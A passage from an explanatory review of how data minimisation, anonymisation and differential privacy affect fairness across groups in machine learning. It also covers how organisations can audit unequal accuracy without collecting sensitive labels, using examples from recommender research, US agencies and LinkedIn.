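Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, tested the effect of model capacity directly. They kept the amount of training text per language the same and measured the loss on the same 12 languages as coverage grew to 200. The average loss rose by 0.080 in an ordinary model and by 0.0135, or 83% less, in a model with 32 "experts", sub-networks of which only one handles each piece of text. This kind of capacity may work better than the extra layers in the CivilComments experiment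 because different languages can use different parts of the model, although nobody assigned experts to languages in advance. In the largest models, the wider mix at first helped the 12 languages and began to harm them only later in training, much as in the Goodreads experiment.

Adding data to cover more groups can leave a model worse for some of the original groups even when its average performance across them has recovered. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times as much computation to return the average loss on the original 50 to its earlier level. The model was still worse on 32 of those 50 languages at that point, but with 2.32 times the computation it was no longer worse on any of them.

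"Interference" sometimes means something weaker than a negative data externality. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) use the word for text that improves a model more slowly than expected. Across 52 language models, they link books and encyclopedias to slower progress on programming tests. Such text might still help a little, in which case removing it without a replacement would make the model worse.

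### Serving a group with less data

A negative data externality does not mean that the organisation should collect fewer records. In the example with 100 records from A and 900 from B, dropping 800 of B's records would lower A's excess error from 0.0091 to 0.0075 but raise B's from 0.0011 to 0.0075. The split model lowers A's error without raising B's. It trains A's model on only 200 records, but the hospital still holds all 1,000. The hospital can delete the extra records without losing accuracy only if no group needs them.

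A small pilot may not reveal the externality. Pooling harms A when there are 400 records from each group, but in a pilot with 40 from each, it lowers A's excess error from 0.025 to 0.015. The hospital would conclude that it should collect and combine everything, and would discover the harm only afterwards. Trying out sources is also laborious, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sources, as Shen and colleagues point out. A hospital that could borrow from 11 others has 2,048 combinations to choose from.

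Similarity measures also do not reliably predict when adding data will make a model worse for a group. The distance measure that Alloula and colleagues tested helped to predict when a group's share of the data matters, but Alastruey and colleagues found that the similarity between translated sentences' representations inside two existing models did not predict interference between languages.

Another approach is to remove particular harmful records instead of a random sample. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate how much each training example raises or lowers accuracy for the worst-served groups, delete the harmful ones and retrain. For a model that classifies faces as old or young, this raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6% and removed far fewer photographs than balancing the groups would have. But making the estimates typically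 requires training 100 models, each on half of the original dataset, so an organisation can delete records only after it has collected and used them.

The method needs group labels only for a smaller validation set. A version that infers the groups did about as well on the same task, reaching 76.0%, but was less accurate than the labelled version on the other three tasks. The researchers also needed real labels to measure how well it worked.

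Rolf and colleagues suggest designing training procedures from the outset to guarantee no negative externalities. A community could then contribute its records without making the model worse for anyone else, which would also remove this argument for using less data. The accuracy case for minimisation would then depend on how little the extra records add. In the shared-average example, with the best weighting, 900 records from B reduce A's excess error to 0.0053, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.0050.

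## What have experiments with reduced, coarsened or noisy data found?

Many direct tests of data minimisation involve recommender systems, because researchers can hide part of a person's history and see how much worse the recommendations get. In a film recommender, the data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, and the system predicts the missing ratings from those of people with similar tastes. Removing some of a user's ratings is called horizontal minimisation. A bad film recommendation matters far less than a missed diagnosis, but these experiments isolate the effect of deliberately removing data.

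### Small average losses, large individual ones

*Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) defines the legal principle mathematically in two ways. In both, the organisation finds the smallest number of ratings, k, that it can keep from each user without losing more quality than it will accept, λ. Global minimisation requires the average loss across users to be no more than λ, while per-user minimisation requires this of every user's loss.

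They tested both on about 2,500 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. They kept the full histories of 70% of users and between 1 and 100 ratings from each of the rest. One standard method, matrix factorisation, describes each user and film by a short list of numbers. Its typical error (root mean squared error, for ratings from 0.5 to 5) was 0.818 with full histories, 0.828 with 15 random ratings per user and 0.876 with a single rating, which meant withholding 99% of those users' data.

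Some individuals had much larger losses than these averages, so global minimisation can succeed even when per-user minimisation fails. The distribution of errors across all users kept roughly the same shape, but users changed places within it, and different people now had the worst recommendations. An audit that compared only the best-served and worst-served users before and after would have found little difference.

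Biega and colleagues examined who lost most, using traits such as the number of ratings a person had given and the variety of genres they watched. For a method that relies on each user's nearest neighbours, these traits explained at most about 10% of the variation in individual losses. All the traits were viewing and rating habits, so the experiment doesn't show whether groups such as women or older people fared worse.

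### A gap that grows as data are added

Sonboli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The trade-off between data minimization and fairness in collaborative filtering*, compared demographic groups using MovieLens ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women. They treated active learning, in which an algorithm chooses what to ask next, as a form of minimisation. They began with 0.2% of the training ratings, then simulated asking every user to rate ten films at a time. They added any ratings that users had given those films in the real data and retrained the model.

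They concluded that nearly all the strategies harmed fairness. Their results for asking about the most popular films first show what this means:

| Stage | Error for women | Error for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.048 | 1.031 | 0.017 |
| After 50 rounds | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.023 |
| After 100 rounds | 0.944 | 0.914 | 0.030 |
| After 300 rounds | 0.898 | 0.856 | 0.042 |
| After 300 rounds, with equal numbers of ratings from women and men | 0.898 | 0.933 | 0.035 (men worse off) |

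The gap widened because predictions improved faster for men than for women. Fairness got worse only in comparison with the start, when the system had almost no data about anybody. An organisation considering minimisation would more naturally compare the result with that from full data, and stopping early did narrow the gap in that comparison. But it also levelled down, leaving both groups with larger errors. The gap in the main experiment was never wider than 0.042 for any strategy at any reported stage.

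Choosing the strategy with the smallest gap in error between women and men could also leave both groups with less accurate predictions. After 50 rounds, asking about popular films gave a gap of 0.023, while asking about whichever film would most reduce overall error gave a gap of 0.034. But the second strategy had lower error for both women (0.966 against 0.972) and men (0.932 against 0.949).

The last row of the table is a cleaner case of levelling down. When the researchers discarded enough of the men's ratings to match the women's, men's error rose from 0.856 to 0.933, while women's stayed at 0.898, so the gap reversed. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, balancing the ratings only narrowed the gap, and Sonboli and colleagues say the reversal needs more investigation. They suggest that an organisation could collect more data from the minority instead of deleting data from the majority.

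The pattern also appears in newer models. Li, Sonboli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with three neural networks in *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering*. They measured accuracy with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when films the person actually chose appear near the top of the list. In one network, asking about popular films widened the gap between women and men from 0.060 after the first round to 0.081 after the fifth. Random questions widened it from 0.011 to 0.031, but produced less accurate recommendations. Gaps between people over and under 45 changed similarly.

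Li and colleagues point out that "less data" could mean fewer questions or fewer answers. People are more likely to have seen popular films, so questions about those films are more likely to get answers. In one of the networks, asking about the films with the highest predicted interest beat asking random questions when the researchers counted questions, but did no better than random when they counted the data collected. A strategy may therefore seem to minimise data because it asks few questions, even though it collects many answers.

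### Is the narrower gap levelling down?

Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025), in *Legal but Unfair*, started from full histories and removed data. They treated 30% of 2,500 MovieLens users as having consented to storage and excluded the rest. They kept 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings from each remaining user, tried seven ways of choosing those ratings, and trained five kinds of model. They measured unfairness as the difference between men's and women's average nDCG.

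Accuracy fell in all 175 combinations of model, strategy and number of ratings. The gap narrowed in 155 of them, and all 20 exceptions came from keeping either each user's favourite films or the films most people had rated. Bufi and colleagues attribute the narrowing mainly to the drop in overall accuracy.

Their figures make it possible to check whether this is levelling down, even though they give only the average score and the gap. The better-served gender cannot score more than the average plus the gap, and the worse-served gender cannot score less than the average minus the gap. These are the results for the nearest-neighbour model with randomly chosen ratings:

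| Ratings kept per user | Average score | Gap | Gap as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.324 | 0.044 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 0.023 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 31% |
| 7 | 0.071 | 0.016 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.041 | 0.003 | 7% |

Cutting full histories to 100 ratings each levelled down recommendation quality for both genders. The better-served gender then scored at most 0.258, below the 0.280 or more that the worse-served gender scored with full histories. With seven ratings each, the better-served gender scored at most 0.087. The same comparison gives the same result for the other four models.

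The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that the narrowing means much. With 15 ratings per user, the absolute gap was smaller than with full histories, but the gap relative to the average score was more than twice as large. When scores are close to zero, the absolute gap between them can only be small.

Keeping only the 15 most widely rated films from each user's history, however, widened the gap in four of the five models. In a matrix-factorisation model, accuracy fell by 24% and the gap doubled, from 0.025 to 0.050. Popular films may describe men's tastes better than women's, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

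Both teams observed gaps that tend to grow with the amount of data. Their conclusions look contradictory because they changed the amount of data in opposite directions. Sonboli and colleagues began with almost no ratings and added more, and they say that minimisation harms fairness. Bufi and colleagues began with all the ratings and removed some, and they say that minimisation usually improves fairness between users.

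### A rule for when to stop collecting

An organisation that accepts some loss of accuracy still has to decide when it has enough data. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, propose stopping when the next record would bring too little improvement. They divide a model's learning curve into three phases. At first the model is poor because it has too few examples, then its error falls steadily as data arrive, and finally extra data hardly help. Their procedure has three steps:

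1. Collect a small batch, such as 2% of the ratings available.
2. Train the model on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve of the form a·x^(−b) to the errors, where x is the number of ratings. Each phase has its own a and b.
3. Calculate the slope of the curve at the current size. If one more rating would reduce the error by less than a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, collect another batch.

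They tested the rule on film ratings and on Google reviews of local businesses. With a threshold of a 0.02 improvement in squared error per 100,000 ratings, the rule stopped collection at 41% of the available reviews. Someone who knew the whole true curve would have stopped at 42%. Fitting a single curve to all three phases delayed the stop until 62%, because that curve extended the steep middle phase into the flat final one. A company that used the single curve would have believed it was minimising data but collected about 50% more than it needed.

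The rule depends on average error, so it can stop too soon for a small group. Suppose a hospital draws 90% of its records from group A and 10% from group B, and each group's error is 5% + 1/√n, as in the earlier worked example. If the hospital stops when 1,000 more records would reduce average error by less than about 0.1 percentage points, it stops at roughly 7,400 records, with an error of 6.2% for A and 8.7% for B. Another 1,000 records from A would lower A's error by only 0.08 points, but 1,000 more from B would lower B's by 1.3 points.

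The hospital could apply the same threshold to each group separately. It would then keep collecting until it had about 6,300 records from each, or 12,600 in total. That is a defensible reading of "adequate", but it requires 70% more data than the average-based rule.

Shanmugam and colleagues also tested two methods that choose individual cells of the table, asking one user about one film when the model is least sure of the answer. These methods reduced the amount of data needed only modestly. On the business reviews, with the same threshold, the ideal stopping point was 36% of the data for one method and 42% for the other, compared with 42% for random collection. The methods took most of their data from a small number of users.

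Those users tended to get better recommendations, so some might have accepted the exchange if asked, but the algorithm made the choice. The methods also did worse when the initial data covered only some of the users, as is usual for a service that people are still joining. For these reasons, Shanmugam and colleagues recommend random collection, even though it appears to use data less efficiently.

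They also drew a learning curve for each user. In all four datasets, about 20% of users got worse predictions as the system collected more data. Some of this is probably noise, since each user's test relied on only a few ratings. Unrepresentative data may explain the rest, as with the negative data externalities described earlier. A rule of collecting data until every user's predictions stop improving would not work for these users, because their curves don't flatten out as expected.

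### Deleting one cell at a time

Organisations need not treat every patient's record alike. One patient's blood pressure may be essential for predicting a disease, while another's adds nothing to their age and symptoms. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, therefore let the organisation decide separately about every cell in the table. Let B_ij equal 1 if it keeps attribute j for patient i, and 0 if it deletes it. The problem is to

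minimise Σ B_ij, subject to J(θ_B) − J(θ) ≤ α.

Here θ is the model trained on all the data, θ_B is the model trained on the data that remains, J is a model's average loss on the complete records, and α is the largest increase in loss the organisation will tolerate. Horizontal minimisation sets a whole row to 0, and suppression sets a whole column to 0.

Nobody can find the exact best set of cells to keep in a realistic table, because each choice requires training a new model, and a table of 10,000 patients with 20 attributes each would have 2^200,000 possible choices. Ganesh and colleagues compared three approximate algorithms with simple baselines such as random deletion. On a bank's marketing records, the best algorithm kept 18.75% of the cells with a 2% drop in accuracy, and 6.25% with a 5% drop.

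Many different selections of cells could reach the same target. Five runs of one algorithm each kept a quarter of the cells, and no two selections overlapped by more than about 26%. Which customers' data was kept therefore depended partly on the algorithm's random numbers, whereas the legal phrase "limited to what is necessary" seems to imply that some particular set of data is necessary.

The constraint has the same weakness as global minimisation, because J is an average. If group B makes up 5% of patients and the hospital tolerates a rise of 2 percentage points in overall error, B's error could rise by 40 points as long as A's stayed the same. The hospital could prevent this by applying the limit to each group, so that R(g) rises by no more than α for every g. It would then probably have to keep more cells.

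Ganesh and colleagues argue that minimisation also puts minority members at greater risk of privacy attacks, because it is likely to delete data that resemble the majority's. They reason that the algorithm can delete parts of a typical patient's record because thousands of similar records remain, but keeps an unusual patient's record because it contains information the model cannot get elsewhere. Someone who steals the database would then get more complete records on the minority.

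They raise this as a question for future research and did not measure privacy or accuracy by group. If they are right, the minority would keep its accuracy but bear more of the privacy risk, so minimisation would create a trade-off between fairness in accuracy and fairness in privacy protection. But the 40-point example shows that the algorithm could also do the reverse and lower the minority's accuracy, because a small group has little effect on the average.

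Their privacy experiments show that the remaining cells can still identify people. They simulated an attacker who tries to match people to their minimised records. For images of handwritten digits, the match was almost always correct even after most algorithms had deleted about 80% of the data. Deleting whole records at random reduced the risk roughly in proportion to the amount deleted, because an attacker cannot match someone to a record that is gone. Keeping only the most useful attributes did not, since a few attributes can be enough to identify someone.

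The researchers more than halved the risk of re-identification on the digits, for the same loss of accuracy, by penalising attributes with many distinct values, which are the most identifying. An organisation that wants to protect a minority would have to build that protection into its objective too, because a smaller table is not necessarily safer.

### Rare records and coarse categories

Anonymisation can disadvantage a small group in the opposite way, by deleting its records first. A common rule, k-anonymity, requires each person to share their combination of identifying attributes with at least k − 1 others. Suppose the hospital with 9,500 patients in A and 500 in B sets k at 5 and wants to release each patient's group, age band and district. Ten age bands and 20 districts give 200 combinations for each group, so the average combination has 47.5 patients in A but only 2.5 in B.

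If patients are spread across the combinations at random, the hospital can release almost all of A's records but only about 120 of B's, and must suppress the other 380 or so. Group B's share of the records falls from 5% to just over 1%, although the rule contains no reference to minorities and applies equally to every combination.

The hospital can avoid most of these deletions by using broader categories. With five age bands and four large districts, there is an average of 25 patients from B per combination, so nearly all the records are kept. Every record becomes less informative, but predictions get worse for some patients than for others. Suppose that in group A the risk of a disease is 20% for patients in their fifties and sixties, while in B it is 10% for those in their fifties and 30% for those in their sixties. If each group has equal numbers of patients in the two decades, merging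 them into a single band for ages 50 to 69 makes no difference to predictions for A, but the best available prediction for B becomes 20%, which is wrong by 10 percentage points for every patient in the band.

Dropping ethnicity would also solve the hospital's problem with rare combinations. Each of the original 200 combinations would then have 50 patients, so the hospital would not need to suppress anything. But it could no longer learn a separate baseline for B or use the released table to check its accuracy for B.

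Staab and colleagues note that an organisation must have full-resolution records before it can produce an anonymised version. This is a weakness for privacy, but it lets the hospital count how many records each group would lose and compare models trained on the two versions before it deletes the originals.

### Noise and clipped gradients

Differentially private training can affect a small group even before the algorithm adds any noise. Ordinary training improves a model in small steps. At each step, every record has a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which that record alone would change the model. To give a privacy guarantee, the algorithm has to limit how far any one person can move the model. It shortens, or clips, every gradient longer than some limit C, and then adds noise in proportion to C:

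update = (1/m) · [Σ g_i · min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise],

where m is the number of records in the step and g_i is the gradient of record i. Records that the model predicts badly have long gradients, so they lose the most from clipping. If the model serves B badly, many of those records will come from B.

Suppose the hospital predicts a single number for everyone. The true value is 0 for 95 patients in A and 10 for five patients in B, and each patient's gradient is the prediction minus the true value. Ordinary training settles at the average, 0.5. With C set at 1, each patient in B contributes a gradient of size 1 instead of 9.5. The gradients from the two groups then balance when 95 times the prediction equals 5, at about 0.05. The error for A falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the error for B rises from 9.5 to 9.95.

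A more flexible model could have a separate parameter for B and would eventually reach 10. But with clipped gradients it would take more steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

Clipping can also help. If those five patients also belonged to A and somebody had typed 10 instead of 0, 0.05 would be much closer to the truth than 0.5. Whether clipping harms or helps a group depends on whether the group's large gradients come from real differences or from errors in the data.

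The noise itself distorts estimates more for small groups. Suppose 10% of patients in each group have a disease, which means 950 cases in A and 50 in B, and the hospital adds noise of about 10 cases to each count. The estimated rate will typically be between 9.9% and 10.1% for A, but between 8% and 12% for B. The estimate for B can therefore be much less precise even when both groups have the same formal protection.

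More noise doesn't always widen the gap, however. With enough noise, a model that answers yes or no would guess at random and be wrong half the time for both groups. The gap would disappear through levelling down, much as it did when recommender systems had only one rating per user.

### Why similar experiments give different answers

The effect of minimising one person's data depends on how much data other people supply. Biega and colleagues and Bufi and colleagues both tested a nearest-neighbour method with seven random ratings per user. nDCG fell by 4% in the first experiment and by 78% in the second. The second team set a harder task, ranking every film that a user had not rated, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But the first team also left 70% of users with complete histories, while the second removed those users. A few people can share very little and still get good recommendations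 from everyone else's data, but there is much less data to draw on when everybody shares very little.

The choice of records can matter more than their number. Bufi and colleagues also used Ambar, a music dataset, and compared listeners from different continents. Keeping each listener's 15 favourite items raised the nearest-neighbour model's average score from 0.132 to 0.150 and reduced the average gap between continents from 0.060 to 0.048. Keeping the 15 least favourite items lowered the score to 0.081 and widened the gap to 0.134. Both versions kept 15 records per person, so a regulator checking only the dataset's size could not tell them apart. In *Less Data, More Questions*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Bufi and colleagues describe keeping favourites as one of the better compromises between accuracy and fairness.

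In all the recommender experiments, researchers or algorithms decided what to remove, and simulated users answered every question the dataset had an answer for. Real people might refuse to disclose particular films or diagnoses, and some groups might refuse more often than others. The results therefore apply more readily to an organisation that limits its own collection than to one that lets people choose what to disclose.

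Whether reducing data improves fairness can depend on how fairness is measured, even when the data and the model are the same. In the nearest-neighbour results for MovieLens, cutting each history to 15 random ratings improved fairness as measured by the absolute gap but worsened it as measured by the gap relative to the average. It also left the worse-served gender with a much lower score. Sonboli and colleagues published each group's error at every stage, so readers could choose a starting point and see which groups had gained or lost.

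## Can unequal accuracy be detected without collecting sensitive data?

An organisation can detect unequal accuracy without keeping a list of who belongs to which group, but it needs some information about group membership. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong about 10.25% of patients, and 5% of patients belong to group B and the rest to group A. Those figures fit error rates of 15% for B and 10% for A. They also fit equal error rates, or a model that is wrong about every patient in B and about 5.5% of those in A. To find out which is true, the hospital has to connect the model's errors to some evidence of who belongs to B. It could ask patients, guess from their names and addresses, or use encrypted answers that its staff cannot read.

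### How many people an audit needs

A small group's measured error can be high or low by chance, so a fairness audit also needs enough people. The standard formula for the number needed in each group to tell two error rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²,

where p_A and p_B are the true error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

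| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group | Random sample needed if one group is 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 10% and 12.5% | 2,500 | 250,000 |

The last column somewhat overstates the sample needed. A random sample of that size gives an almost exact estimate of the majority's error, so fewer people from the minority are enough. An auditor would need about 400 people from the minority, and so 40,000 in total, to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. But an auditor who already knew everyone's group could pick 680 people from each and examine only 1,360 records. Knowing one more attribute about each person (less vertical minimisation) therefore lets the auditor examine far fewer people (more horizontal minimisation).

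Missed diagnoses are harder to audit than overall errors, because only patients who develop the disease can have one. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 new patients, 500 of them in B, and one in ten develops the disease. If the model misses 10% of cases in A and 15% in B, the hospital has only 50 cases in B and about a one in six chance of detecting the difference.

### When nobody has the labels

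REM!X was a prototype app from Alpha Health, part of the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, that recommended activities to people with anxiety or stress. *Ethics Audit* (Martín Zamorano, Galdon Clavell and colleagues, 2020) describes how the consultancy Eticas and a researcher from Pompeu Fabra University examined the app for bias. Early in the audit, Eticas advised the company to collect less data, particularly on gender and location. The company removed both, along with age and education.

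The auditors had planned to sort users into groups, decide which groups needed protection, choose measures of bias and compare the results. But the company no longer had any data on users' protected attributes. Its training datasets didn't include them either, and each of its user tests had involved fewer than eight people. The only study that compared users by gender and age looked at how long people kept using the app, and it found no relevant differences.

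The auditors read 206 reviews in Google's app store and guessed the reviewers' gender, mostly from names and photographs. They attributed 61 reviews to women and about 23 to men. One of the app's suggestions was to paint your nails, illustrated with a picture of a woman's hands, but the auditors could not tell whether women saw it more often than men. The auditors also thought that removing location had made the recommendations worse. One reviewer complained that the app had suggested tidying their room while they were on public transport.

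The auditors judged the risk of discrimination to be low and decided that collecting sensitive data for a trial would be disproportionate. That seems reasonable for a free app that suggests hobbies. But their finding of no direct evidence of discrimination means little, because they had no way to look for it. For future projects, they recommended trials with more than 200 people. A trial with 200 people, split evenly between two groups, would detect a difference between rates of 10% and 15% only about one time in five. It would reliably detect only much larger gaps, such as 10% against 25%.

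The US government has had the same problem on a larger scale. In January 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess whether their programmes served racial and other groups equitably. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford University policy brief, examines the plans that 25 agencies filed in response. Twenty-one agencies described a lack of demographic data as a substantial barrier. Eight agencies planned to change their forms, four to link records, two to run surveys and one to infer the missing data. Thirteen gave only partial or generic descriptions of what they would do.

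Gupta and colleagues blame data minimisation first. The Privacy Act of 1974 tells agencies to collect only the personal data they need for their mission and restricts sharing between agencies. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 makes it slow to add a question to a form. But they also describe old computer systems, fear of lawsuits and worry that people asked about their race would stop responding. Changing privacy law would remove none of these obstacles. The restrictions also did not keep race out of government records. As late as 2022, the Department of Agriculture filled gaps by "visual observation", which meant guessing a person's race from their appearance.

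The brief argues that an agency needs demographic data to provide its services equitably, so collecting the data is compatible with minimisation. It also recommends keeping the data away from staff who make decisions about individuals. For example, the Treasury's tax analysts could have census data on race, but the teams that choose whom to audit could not.

In 2024, the White House budget office revised the government's racial categories. As Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, the revision added a Middle Eastern or North African category, merged the questions on race and ethnicity, and gave agencies until March 2029 to adopt the new standard. But on 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that had required the equity assessments and signed another directing agencies not to ask for gender identity on their forms.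 Agencies could end up with more detailed racial categories but no government-wide order to compare how well their programmes serve each group.

### Should organisations collect the labels at all?

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) argue that collecting labels to make a system fairer can harm the people it is supposed to help. They describe three dangers that good security alone would not remove, though they do not oppose all collection.

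Collecting sensitive data can expose people to surveillance. Governments and companies have often monitored disadvantaged communities closely in the name of improving services, so members have reason to distrust another request for data. An organisation can also use what some people disclose to make inferences about others who disclosed nothing. And people may stop sharing information even when sharing it benefits them. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer of them shared their status on the app.

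Misclassification is another danger. A form may have no category that fits, or may combine groups whose experiences differ, as "Asian American and Pacific Islander" does. Even an accurate answer may not suit the audit. If an employer discriminates against people who look Black, the relevant label is the race others perceive, which may differ from the box the applicant ticks. For some people, the right answer also changes over time.

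The third danger is that the organisation holding the data decides what counts as unfair treatment. It chooses the groups, the measure and the size of gap that matters, and it can adjust a system until the system passes its test. The insurance industry, for example, used risk statistics to defend charging some groups more, and called this "actuarial fairness". An audit can also distract from whether anyone should use the system at all.

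There are also strong reasons to collect labels. Andrus and Villeneuve themselves point out that many US states and localities left race out of their early COVID-19 records, which hid how badly the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities. Removing group labels from a model's inputs doesn't reliably prevent discrimination either, because other attributes can stand in for them. It also leaves fewer ways to correct a model. *Designing fair and compliant AI*, a study from the University of Turku, trained models to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a widely used dataset on US defendants. Models trained without race were fairer at the outset and slightly less accurate. But only a few corrections, all applied after training, were still possible, and one method produced most of the improvement.

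The surveillance argument is strongest against permanently labelling every user's account. An audit needs labels only for a sample of people, and only for as long as it takes to calculate a few rates, and the people who run the system never need to see them. The technical methods below are attempts to make use of these narrower requirements. They do much less about who defines unfair treatment. Andrus and Villeneuve would address that by giving the people the data describes a part in governing it.

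### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

An organisation that cannot ask people for their ethnicity can estimate it. The usual method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables on surnames and places:

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) · Pr(g | r) / Σ_r′ Pr(r′ | s) · Pr(g | r′).

Here r is a racial or ethnic group, s is a surname and g is an area. Suppose 40% of people with a patient's surname belong to group B and the rest belong to group A. Suppose also that 3% of everyone in B and 1% of everyone in A live in the patient's area. The probability that the patient belongs to B is then (0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%.

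The auditor can count a patient with a 67% probability of being in B as 0.67 of a person in B and 0.33 of a person in A, rather than assigning the patient to one group. The estimated error for B is then the average loss across all patients, weighted by each patient's probability of being in B.

This can make a gap look much smaller than it is. Suppose half the patients have an 80% probability of belonging to B and the other half have a 20% probability. The model's true error rate is 15% for B and 10% for A, regardless of a patient's surname or area. Its error rate is then 14% in the first half and 11% in the second. The weighted estimates are 13.4% for B and 11.6% for A, so a gap of 5 percentage points appears as 1.8. An auditor would need about 1,900 patients in each half to detect the gap with 80% power, compared with 680 in each group if the labels were certain. The extra patients would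 make the estimate more precise, but the gap would still appear as 1.8.

How much the gap shrinks depends on why the model fails. If its errors depend on where patients live, and it fails equally often for neighbours in A and B, the weighted estimate is correct on average. If it fails because of something that names and addresses do not capture, such as skin tone in a photograph, the estimate will miss much of the gap. The method is therefore poorly suited to a skin cancer detector and better suited to a model that relies heavily on postcodes.

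The method guesses people's ethnicity without their knowledge and reveals the guesses to whoever runs it. It can only use the groups in the census tables, so it cannot separate Vietnamese from Japanese Americans, for example. Andrus and Villeneuve conclude that inference is among the riskiest options for both accuracy and privacy, and that organisations use it mainly because it is easy. Asking people gives the most accurate labels, but many won't answer. Paying staff to label people from photographs or text is expensive and less accurate, but it can suit an audit of discrimination based on appearance.

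### Adding up answers that nobody can read

Multi-party computation lets two organisations calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to each other. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, describe a version for auditing hiring software:

1. After applying for a job, a candidate gives their group membership, coded as a number x, to a trusted third party such as a research centre.
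2. The third party picks a random number r and splits x into two shares, x + r and x − r. If x is 1 and r is 37, the shares are 38 and −36.
3. The third party keeps one share, and the hiring company gets the other. Neither share means anything by itself, but their average is x.
4. The two organisations run an encrypted calculation on the shares and learn only the final result, such as the proportion of each group that got an interview.

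Counting the people in group B is simple if their code is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Each organisation adds up its own shares, and the average of the two totals is the number of people in B. Comparing outcomes takes further encrypted steps, because the calculation has to combine each person's group with their result.

This method adds no noise, so the result is exact for the people who took part. The company never learns any candidate's ethnicity. But in this version the third party receives x and chooses r, so candidates have to trust it to delete both. If the organisations run the audit twice and only one candidate joins in between, the difference between the results may reveal that candidate's group. Encryption doesn't prevent this, so organisations need rules on minimum group sizes and repeated audits.

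### An encrypted audit at LinkedIn

The professional network LinkedIn combines guessed labels with encryption in a system called PPRE, which Osoba and colleagues built to test its rankings and recommendations. About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity. This group is large but not typical of the membership. Among the white members in this group, 35% held senior jobs, while PPRE's estimate for white members in general was 23%. The team tried to correct for such differences statistically. The corrected estimates showed gaps in the right direction, but the size of the gaps was hard to estimate accurately.

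Two teams within LinkedIn carry out each test. The responsible AI team handles the demographic data, and the product team has the results of the system being tested.

1. The responsible AI team estimates each member's probability of belonging to six groups, using BISG and the members' own answers. It randomly changes about 5% of those answers and lowers very high probabilities, so that nobody can pick out the members who answered.
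2. It encrypts the probabilities and the member IDs, sends them to the product team and deletes the originals. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and results and sends those too. The responsible AI team adds its layer to these IDs. Two layers give the same code in either order, so the team can match the rows without learning whose they are. It then deletes the IDs.
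4. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have names attached. It multiplies the encrypted results by them and adds up the products, using a form of encryption that allows this without decryption.
5. The product team decrypts the totals for each group and calculates the averages. It never sees an individual's probabilities.

The encryption adds almost no error. In a test on artificial data, the encrypted calculation matched the true values to within 0.0003. But the encrypted system was expensive to build and test. Osoba and colleagues estimate that testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing an ordinary system.

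They report low bias in both systems they tested. One system ranks members, and its test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else. The other recommends items to members, and its test compared recommendation quality across all six groups.

The results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they seem. LinkedIn counts a difference as a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than an ordinary significance test. With 680 people in each group and known labels, this rule would detect a difference between error rates of 15% and 10% about half the time, while an ordinary test would detect it about 80% of the time. LinkedIn has far more members than that, but using guessed labels shrinks the measured gaps, and the intervals leave out the uncertainty in the guesses. In the recommendation test, every group's score was below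 80% of the average for the full test data. The team thinks the most likely reason is that it had to exclude members outside the United States and in some US states.

LinkedIn also chose the groups, the measures and the threshold, and it employs both teams. PPRE does much to protect members from having their ethnicity exposed, but it doesn't address the objection that the company being audited decides what counts as unfair.

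### Noisy totals from people's own devices

Another approach leaves the sensitive data on each person's phone. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, examines a method called differentially private federated statistics. The phone stores the person's group and whether the system worked for them. It does its part of the calculation itself, so there is no central database to steal, and added noise hides each person's contribution. Apple, a member of Partnership on AI, presented its use of the method for two expert workshops. It uses the method with a feature that lets people in the United States store an identity card on their phone. A fairness audit could check whether the feature fails more often for some groups. Partnership on AI's *Premise of the Project* explains that the workshops discussed the method in general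 and did not assess how well Apple's version worked.

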